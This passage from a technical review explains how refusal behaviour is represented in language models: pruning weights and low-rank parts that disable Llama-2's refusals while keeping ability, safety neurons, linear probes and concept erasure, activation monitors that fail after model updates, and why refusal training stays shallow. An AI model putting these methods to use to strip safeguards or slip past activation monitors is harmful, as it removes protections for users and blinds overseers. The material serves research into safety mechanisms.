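| B | −1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
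| E | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| F | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The top three weights for safety are A, B and C, and the top three for ability are D, A and F. Removing the ability weights from the safety list leaves B and C. F is the largest weight in the table but hardly affects refusals, because its slope for refusals is almost zero.

If the scores added up, deleting A, B and C would remove 2.20 of safety importance and 1.05 of ability importance. Deleting only B and C would remove 1.30 of safety importance and 0.25 of ability importance. Leaving A in place therefore gives up some of the effect on refusals but avoids most of the damage to the model's abilities. The result depends on how long the lists are. With five weights on the ability list, C would also be left in place and only B would be deleted.

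### What happened in Llama-2

Wei and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models, which had public weights and extensive safety training. They measured attack success as the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered without any of the usual refusal phrases, and ability as the average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding.

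In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing under 3% of the weights raised attack success to nearly 1, both in ordinary use and under two kinds of adversarial pressure. Average accuracy, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5. The researchers tried many lengths for the two lists and reported the best trade-offs, so the result shows that such a set of weights exists, but other reasonable lengths might not isolate one.

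The loss of ability was somewhat larger than it appears from these numbers, because random guessing would score about 0.375. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers, and the others normally offer four. A model that fell from 0.58 to 0.50 would have lost almost two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

When the researchers instead removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Attack success was again very high, but that means little for a model this badly damaged. Each removal took out less than 3% of the weights, so the difference in accuracy comes from which weights were removed.

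The contrast suggests that many of the weights most important for refusal are also essential to the model's other abilities. The set difference isolates the weights that refusal depends on but performance on the six tests mostly does not. Safety can therefore be easy to remove even when it overlaps heavily with ability, because an adversary only has to find the weights that don't overlap.

Another check supports the safety scores. Removing a random 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 0.5, whereas removing those with the lowest safety scores left accuracy largely stable and made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly harder to attack. Choosing attention components by how well a probe could detect harmfulness from them worked less well than the set difference. Freezing the safety-critical weights did little to stop fine-tuning from undoing the safeguards.

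### Low-rank parts

A model's weights are arranged in matrices, rectangular tables that turn one list of numbers into another. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which measures the input along one direction and produces an output along another. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of parts needed. A low-rank piece of a matrix has only a few parts, but adding or removing it can slightly change every entry in the table.

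Wei and colleagues looked for the directions that contributed most to each matrix's output during refusals (safety directions), and separately for those that contributed most during ordinary answers (ability directions). They then kept only the component of the safety directions at right angles to the ability directions, because the two kinds can partly overlap and removing only exact matches would miss this.

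Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusal. In one case, attack success reached 0.71 in ordinary use and above 0.9 under adversarial pressure, while accuracy stayed at its original 0.58. This result is better evidence than the one for single weights that refusal can be damaged without damaging the model's other abilities. But accuracy fell to 0.38 when the researchers removed just the top safety-related rank without the orthogonalization step.

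Permanently erasing a refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, is also a low-rank change. They removed the same direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, whereas Wei and colleagues looked for separate directions in each matrix.

### Where safety and ability overlap

Wei and colleagues took the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for ability in each matrix, and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the six-weight example, one list is A, B and C and the other is D, A and F. They share one weight out of five, so the index is 0.2. Two random selections of 5% would have an index of about 0.026.

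The overlap was lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, and the low-rank comparison gave the same pattern. The researchers suggest that MLP layers store more differentiated knowledge, as earlier work on factual recall had indicated, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because attention moves information between tokens, which both refusals and helpful answers need.

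Part of the overlap may come from how the weights are scored. The scores for both lists multiply a slope by the same weight, so an unusually large weight is more likely to rank high on both, whatever it does. If attention matrices contain more such weights, they would show more overlap even if their functions were no more entangled.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, were more pessimistic about separating safety from general ability. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. They then trained the models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. This part improved mathematical ability and increased harmfulness more than the part along random directions did. When the training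 data mixed both kinds of example, removing the safety directions from the weight change reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear part of the weights or activations is specific to safety. This seems to conflict with the Llama-2 results because the two studies looked for different things. They examined the directions that account for most of what training changed, and a small part specific to refusal could easily be missing from those. The set difference used on Llama-2 is designed to discard whatever is large and shared. The evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues is therefore stronger against defences that try to preserve safety by protecting the main directions of change than against the Llama-2 results.

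How cleanly weights can be separated also depends on the behaviour they support. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a related method to remove weights that support factual recall, which reduced both the models' trivia scores and their ability to write harmful answers. But removing the weights that support harmful answers suppressed those answers with limited losses on standard tests.

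Safety training appears to increase this separation. The removal cut the harm score by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 48% in the version without chat training, while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The two versions also differ in other training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety examples.

Standard tests can miss a removal's effects on harmless topics close to the forbidden ones. After the same kind of removal, the Llama chat model refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The Qwen models mostly still answered such questions, but often apologised first. The Llama-2 tests may have missed similar effects, since six tests cannot cover everything a removed weight might have done.

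### Looking for refusal in neurons

Papers use "neuron" in at least three senses, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Wei and colleagues call each entry of a weight matrix a neuron. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a neuron is a whole row of a matrix. The more usual meaning is a unit inside the MLP, and each such unit in Llama-2 7B has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. So 3% of "neurons" in the Llama-2 pruning results means 3% of weights, not 3% of MLP units.

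Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied MLP units by trying to add safety rather than remove it. They gave three models safety training and identified the units whose activity changed most. They then ran the version of each model from before safety training, with those units' activity copied from the trained version. Copying about 20,000 units, 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the trained version's safety score. Copying the same number of random units had no effect. However, the safety training was a light form that could only rescale MLP activity, so the experiment could not have found a contribution from changes in attention.

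The units that mattered for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered for helpfulness, and much less with those that mattered for reasoning. Copying activity in about 15,000 shared units from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained model made the latter more helpful and less safe. The reverse swap made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. Safety and helpfulness can therefore depend on the same units in different ways, and the amount of overlap alone doesn't show whether they support or interfere with each other. *NeuroBreak* also reports that many safety neurons contribute to general ability, and it focuses on those more specific to safety.

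Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) studied whether safety training creates these neurons or adapts existing ones. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, they compared eight Llama and Qwen models with and without chat training, from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Both kinds of model had neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. In the two small models that the researchers mapped in detail, these neurons were mostly in the last tenth of the layers. Suppressing such neurons made all the chat models refuse less often. In the models without chat training, the researchers report that changing them altered the content of the text but did not switch refusal on or off. They conclude that training gives existing neurons a new function.

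Most of the models without chat training hardly refused anything, so there was little refusal to suppress. The largest one, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 35% of harmful requests, and suppressing the neurons reduced this to 21%. Orgad and colleagues also saw refusals in Qwen models without chat training and suspect that the pretraining data contained examples of them. A more telling result came from strengthening the neurons, which did not produce refusals in these models but could make refusals firmer in chat models.

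The studies also disagree about which layers contain the weights responsible for refusal. Orgad and colleagues used the set difference to select refusal weights across a whole model, and found that removing only those in five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as removing all of them. In all three of their models, these layers were around the middle or somewhat later, not in the last tenth. Both findings can be right if middle layers determine whether the model refuses and late layers produce the wording, since disrupting either step would stop the refusal. Orgad and colleagues found no similarly small range of layers for the weights that support harmful answers.

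Some safety neurons appear to work across several languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* identifies a subset shared between well-resourced languages, such as English, and languages with less training data. Suppressing these neurons weakened safety in several of the less-resourced languages at once, and reinforcing them made safeguards in those languages more consistent.

Orgad and colleagues, Herring and colleagues, and *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) all report much smaller critical sets than the 3% found in Llama-2. It is less clear whether the methods find the same weights. Orgad and colleagues compared two sets that each suppress refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and describe their overlap, 0.02%, as close to zero. If that figure is a Jaccard index, which they use elsewhere, it would be tiny however much the sets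 overlapped, because one is far smaller than the other. For example, a set of one weight contained in a set of 100 gives an index of only 0.01. The two sets may be almost entirely separate, or much of the smaller one may lie inside the larger.

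## What a probe finds, and what it does not show

Researchers chose most of the directions and weights discussed so far because changing them changed a model's refusals. A probe only reads a model's activations, so it can find information in them even if the model doesn't use that information.

### A linear probe

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many requests, record the activations at one layer, label each request as harmful or harmless, and fit a classifier to the labelled activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the activation $x$ by a weight, add the results, and then add a constant $b$:

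$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A score above a chosen threshold, often zero, counts as harmful. The weights $w$ belong to the probe, and the model does not use them.

In the earlier two-number example, the harmful requests were at (7, 4) and (9, 6) and the harmless ones at (5, 1) and (3, 3). A probe with $w$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $b$ = −6.9 gives the harmful requests scores of 1.1 and 3.9 and the harmless ones −2.3 and −2.7, so it classifies all four correctly. Only the part of the activation along $w$ affects the score, as Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. If the activation at (7, 4) moved at right angles to $w$, to (4, 8), it would still score 1.1.

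High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that a probe will work on new requests. When activations have more entries than there are examples, some direction will separate any two groups of examples perfectly, as Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP*. A probe trained on activations of 4,096 numbers can therefore memorise a few hundred requests, so researchers have to score it on new ones. They usually report accuracy or the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

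### Present, used and needed

A model may use the information that a probe reads without relying on it for safe behaviour. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied how the open model OLMo-3-7B represents moral content, such as whether a story involves right or wrong conduct. A linear probe read this content with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages examined. The model also used this content. Swapping part of it between the activations for closely matched requests changed the model's moral judgements, and swapping more changed them further. But the effect on refusals levelled off once a single direction, the one for harm, had been swapped. About three-quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the moral content.

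Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero, while the probe still detected moral content perfectly and the model's moral judgements barely changed. So the model still had and used most of the moral information, but its refusals did not depend on it. The swapping test covered only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a similar check suggested that refusals in Llama-3.1-8B draw on moral content more broadly. It is therefore unclear how common this pattern is.

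In other cases, refusals do depend partly on the information a probe detects. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, ablating a learned harm direction at one layer cut refusals from about 94% to about 60%. A probe's accuracy would not have distinguished this direction from the moral content in OLMo-3.

### The attention heads of Llama-2

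Wei and colleagues tested whether probe accuracy could guide a search for the parts of a model that refusals depend on. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, each of which selects its own information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a separate probe on the output of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2 7B chat, and more than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 0.95 accuracy.

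They then removed the heads with the most accurate probes, from 10 heads up to 300. At any level of remaining ability, this weakened refusals less than removing the components selected by the set difference.

Over 500 heads scored this highly, so accuracy could hardly have singled out a few important ones. Once an early layer has written a signal of harm into the residual stream, later heads can read it whether or not they contribute to the refusal. However, the comparison tested more than probing, because the researchers had to remove all of a head's weights (about 2 million) together, while the set difference selects weights one at a time. This difference in precision probably explains some of the gap, and Wei and colleagues recommend looking at smaller units and at the MLP layers.

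High accuracy can also come from the wording of the examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of data, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases, without access to the models, did almost as well as the probes on the familiar data.

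To see what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with innocent content and kept the grammar. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers also reworded some of the innocent requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. These probes had evidently learned a style of phrasing, but the activations may still contain a better signal.

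Tsatsos used training data in which wording is a poor guide to harm. It included harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, alongside harmful ones containing the same verb. Probes trained on this data beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On other data, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes therefore seem to detect something beyond wording, but are still partly influenced by whether a request sounds harmful.

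### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

One way to test whether a model needs the information a probe finds is to erase that information and see what changes. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict a property, delete the direction it uses, train another on what is left, and repeat. The aim is to make the data linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the property more accurately than always guessing the most common label would.

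When the method was used to remove the association of words with men or women from lists of numbers that represent words, a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting that association fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. But a small nonlinear network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy, so much of the information had survived in a form that linear classifiers could not detect.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a simple condition for linear guarding, which they define in terms of loss instead of accuracy. No linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same average activation. (This holds for convex losses, which include the usual ones for training classifiers.) Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups,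 it amounts to

$$x' = x - d\,\frac{d \cdot \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d \cdot \Sigma^{-1}d}$$

where $d$ is the difference in means, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary and vary together. If the activations vary equally in all directions, this is the directional ablation described earlier, except that it moves each activation to the average value along $d$ instead of to zero. Ordinary ablation of the difference in means also makes the two averages equal, so it too satisfies the condition at the layer and token where researchers computed the averages. A probe at another layer or token may still work.

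The guarantee does not rule out every useful classifier. Suppose that after erasure three harmful requests lie at 2, 2 and −4 along some direction, and three harmless ones all lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so ordinary training would find no useful linear classifier. Yet a threshold at 1 would catch two of the three harmful requests without a false alarm, and a nonlinear rule that flagged anything far from 0 would catch all three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the two groups have equal averages.

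Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they might recover what a linear method has erased. In at least one case, they did not fully compensate for the erasure. When the researchers erased linear information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect.

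The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion. When used to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and had the largest effect on the model's predictions at layer 6. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues trust the LEACE result more because removing hundreds of dimensions can do damage unrelated to parts of speech. Probes detect parts of speech best at layers earlier than 11, so the layer where information is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where the model relies on it most.

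A developer cannot protect refusals by erasing the signal that a probe uses to find them. Brugere and colleagues note that applying the erasure methods INLP or LEACE to refusal would remove the refusals too. Their defence instead trains the model to keep refusing while moving its activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together.

### The probe as a safeguard

Developers also use probes to monitor deployed models. If a request scores above the threshold, the system can block it or pass it to a slower, more careful check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed probes the company now runs on its hosted models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to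 judge the request.

A probe gives almost no protection on an open-weight model, because anyone can run the model without it, just as they can without the filters that developers ship alongside such models. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe is a list of 4,097 numbers stored beside the model. An adversary can remove it without finding a direction or editing a weight, and the model loses no ability.

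Users of a hosted model do not have this option. The provider's difficulty is that the probe was fitted to one version of the model and will work on later versions only if the relevant features stay roughly where they were.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in ordinary ways without changing the probes. Quantisation did little harm. After fine-tuning, however, 43% to 54% of the test cases lost at least 0.05 AUC, depending on the method, and 13.75% fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, 36% for probes that detect harmfulness, and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

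Probes retrained on the fine-tuned models typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than destroyed it. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the signal of harmfulness largely survives when a model learns to accept harmful instructions. A provider that sells fine-tuning might therefore still be able to detect harmful requests by refitting the probe after a customer's training has weakened the model's refusals.

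Other studies found smaller losses. Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to their chat versions and to versions trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but on the main test set the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A direction rotated by 35° still has 82% of its length along the original, which helps explain the small change. Some of the difference from Duan's results may arise because Tsatsos averaged activations over several tokens and chose the best layer, whereas Duan used only the last token and tested six fixed layers.

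AUC measures only the ranking of requests, so it can stay stable despite a serious failure. Suppose an update adds 2.5 to every score in the two-number example. The harmful requests then score 3.6 and 6.4, and the harmless ones 0.2 and −0.2. The ranking is still perfect, but a threshold of zero now flags a harmless request.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in real updates to public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests and did not change it after the update. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's detection of harmful requests fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than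 0.0058, so a provider that checked only the AUC would have missed these failures.

Results on repairs need the same care. Duan mapped the new activations back towards the old ones and counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC. All 111 damaged cases tested met that standard. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair. The false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one version and in 13 with the other. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless requests worked better and needed no new labels.

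None of these updates were meant to evade probes, but someone who controls a model's training can also change its activations so that probes miss what they were trained to detect.

Even when the model stays the same, users may send inputs unlike those in the probe's training data. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99.13% of those placed in very long prompts full of computer code. The probe failed on long prompts because averaging dilutes a few high scores. If 50 tokens each score 10 and the other 999,950 score 0, the average is only 0.0005. A redesigned probe, which uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text, missed 3.03% of the long prompts after training only on short ones. It still missed 26.25% of conversations that turned harmful over several turns, and no design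 they tried did best on every kind of input.

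## Why refusal training produces a part that is easy to remove

The directions, weights and neurons that control a chat model's refusals must come from ordinary training, since nobody designed them. A common hypothesis is that safety training needs to change little because it comes after the model has formed its abilities. By then the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and it has trained on enough text to be able to write a refusal. Safety training only has to link harmful requests to refusals, which may take only a small change.

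### A wrapper around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues gave an early version of this hypothesis in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They argued that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of an ability and rarely deletes or rebuilds the ability itself. The wrapper makes it look as if the ability has changed.

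They tested this on small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, almost always the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

After fine-tuning, the model was bad at counting *a*s. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the model worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations. Both results were clearest when each training step was small, as is usual in fine-tuning. Larger steps sometimes also changed the underlying computation.

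The shortcut in the data made a wrapper especially likely, so the researchers also tried a more realistic case. They pretrained models to write short stories, some with plot twists, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Then they trained the models on twists again. Within 30 to 300 steps, the models' loss on stories with twists fell to a level that a control model, pretrained without twists, never reached. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept much of what they needed to write twists. However, the experiment used tiny models and did not test refusals.

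Some evidence from larger models fits the same pattern. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after chat training. The two versions stored facts in nearly the same places, with correlations of at least 0.98 across seven datasets, and the direction that separates true statements from false ones barely moved. The refusal direction changed more, since ablating the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while ablating the direction from the version before chat training cut them only to 95%.

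So the knowledge was old and the control over refusal was mostly new, a split that Herring and colleagues also found in neurons.

### The first few words

If safety training makes only a small change, that change may be concentrated in one part of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment.

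"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested two base models, which had no safety training, by making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama-2 7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma 7B. People in ordinary text rarely decline to help and then help anyway, so the base models had already learned to continue a refusal. Safety training could therefore make them look safe just by getting them to start their answers with a refusal.

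The chat versions do seem to rely on this. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

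Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the chat model gives token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the base model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If the chat model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, it is 0.02. In harmful answers, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

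"Shallow" is a matter of degree, however. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 early in the answer for Llama 3.1 8B, falling to about 0.5 later, which is not negligible. Some of the later divergence may reflect style rather than safety, because the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

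Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data and rewards explain why refusal is concentrated at the start of an answer. People who write example refusals do not begin with harmful advice and then switch to refusing, so the examples never show how to recover from a bad start. When training rewards the model's own answers instead, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad start, so it is not penalized for handling one badly.

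Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the training signal. When a model learns to produce a token, training pushes up that token's score with strength $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its answer, the push has strength 0.95. If it gives "that" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot help with", the push is only 0.02. Most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal because the rest needs little correction.

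They proved this as a theorem for two common training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If every later token already has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of the later probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model, so later tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient when $\epsilon$ is near zero.

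Real models fall far short of that condition. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the bound equals $C$, which is too loose to rule anything out. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem does not show how strong it is in practice.

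Bach and colleagues have a different explanation. An early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that affect it receive signals from many parts of the loss, whereas a late token mostly affects its own part. This would apply to any kind of fine-tuning, so it does less to explain why refusals in particular should be shallow.

Neither mechanism makes shallowness unavoidable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers arranged DPO training in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. But the opening of an answer still matters a great deal in recent models. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on harmful examples cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92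 to 0.03–0.07.

### From one opening to one direction

Shallow alignment concerns which words training changes, but does not by itself explain why a single direction inside the model would control refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links the two by proposing that if nearly all the refusals in the training data begin with the same word, they push the model's activations in nearly the same direction.

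To choose the first word of an answer, a model compares its final activation with a list of numbers for each possible token. The better the match, the higher the token's probability. Suppose a training example has a refusal that begins with token $r$. The loss on that first token falls fastest when the activation moves along

$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the list for token $k$ and $p_k$ is its current probability. The activation moves towards the list for the desired word and away from the average of the words the model was expecting.

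Suppose a model has only four words, "I", "Sure", "To" and "Sorry", and each word's score is one entry of the activation. For one harmful request, the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. If the training refusal begins with "I", the push on the activation is (1, 0, 0, 0) − (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) = (0.9, −0.8, −0.1, 0). For a second request, "To" is the most likely word instead, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. If that refusal also begins with "I", the push is (0.9, −0.1, −0.8, 0).

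The two requests are quite different, but their pushes have a cosine similarity of 0.66 because they share the large first entry. If the second refusal had begun with "Sorry", its push would have been (−0.1, −0.1, −0.8, 1), and the cosine similarity would have been about 0.04. Over thousands of examples with the same opening, the shared part adds up and much of the rest averages out.

### Stable rank

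To measure how concentrated a set of pushes is, Labunets uses stable rank. Write each push as one row of a matrix $M$. Then

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of the squares of all its entries, divided by the largest part of that sum that any single direction can account for. If all the rows lie along one line, that direction accounts for the whole sum and the stable rank is 1. If the rows are spread evenly over five directions at right angles, the best single direction accounts for a fifth of the sum and the stable rank is 5. Unlike ordinary rank, which counts every direction however faint, stable rank gives faint directions little weight.

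A lemma gives the stable rank of the training targets themselves. Let $E$ have one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. If there are $N$ refusals, and the commonest first token opens $c_{\max}$ of them, then

$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals with the commonest opening. The proof is short. Each row contains a single 1, so the squares add up to $N$. No row has entries in two columns, so the direction that accounts for most is the column of the commonest token, and it accounts for $c_{\max}$.

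The stable rank is 10/10 = 1 for ten refusals that all begin with "I", and 10/2 = 5 for ten refusals split equally among five openings. Rare variants raise it only slightly. If six of the ten begin with "I" and the other four each begin with a different word, there are still five openings, but the stable rank is 10/6, or about 1.7.

At least 96.1% of the refusals that Qi and colleagues collected from Llama-2 begin with "I", as in "I cannot" or "I apologize", so their stable rank would be at most 1/0.961 = 1.04, close to the minimum of 1. These refusals are the model's outputs rather than its training examples, but it presumably learned them from similar text.

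The lemma covers only the targets. The refusal direction appears in the middle of the model, and the training signal must pass back through many layers to reach it. A second theorem limits how much each layer can change the stable rank, if the layer acts on every example as the same invertible matrix. The limit is a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any direction. Even with a $\kappa$ of 2, the limit over eight layers is a factor of $4^8$, or 65,536, so the theorem gives little guidance about real models.

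Labunets measured the effect of varied refusal openings in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 16 layers. The test paired a fixed set of 80 harmful requests with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients in layers 7 to 15 rose as the openings became more varied. The stable rank was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so the effect reached the middle of the model.

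Training changes weights rather than activations, so a gradient on activations does not show how training would actually move them. In another test, Labunets changed the weights very slightly to make one refusal's first word more likely, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights before trying the next example. On average, the activations moved towards the refusal direction, but they moved the opposite way when the target was a random English word or the beginning of a compliant answer. The stable rank of these movements was between about 1 and 3, close to that of the differences between individual harmful requests and the harmless average.

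The match was only partial, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 between the main axis of the movements and the refusal direction at layer 7. The measurements also come from the finished chat model, which already had a refusal direction. Making "I" more likely in such a model may just increase its use of the existing mechanism, so the test is weaker evidence about how that mechanism first arose.

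### Tests on OLMo-2

The developers of OLMo-2 published versions from several stages of its training, so we can see when a working refusal direction appears. On 60 harmful requests, the base model rarely refused, and ablating its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablation reduced its refusals. Ablation reduced refusals considerably more after the later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, although the direction stayed much the same.

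Du and colleagues had found a similar difference in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablation cut refusals only from 99% to 79% in a version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, but removed almost all of them in the full chat model. Different organisations trained the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the later training stages. The OLMo-2 comparison does not isolate it either, because each stage also used different data.

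Stable rank does not explain this difference. In OLMo-2, it was about the same after supervised fine-tuning as after the later stages, yet refusal was easier to disable in the later versions. Concentrated openings may help explain why one direction matters so much, but something else evidently affects how completely a model depends on that direction.

Labunets then tested whether ablation has less effect when refusals have more varied openings. One comparison used nine sets of 80 requests that OLMo-2 already refused. In each set, the refusals paired with the requests in the original dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. In the sets with more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and ablation reduced refusals slightly less and increased harmful answers less. But each set contained different requests, and the sets with more varied refusals may have covered more varied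 topics. The model's own refusals of these requests also had much less varied openings than the dataset's refusals.

Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of a model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common refusal openings. The experiment compared the copies at the first point where each refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings led to a higher stable rank and a smaller effect from ablation.

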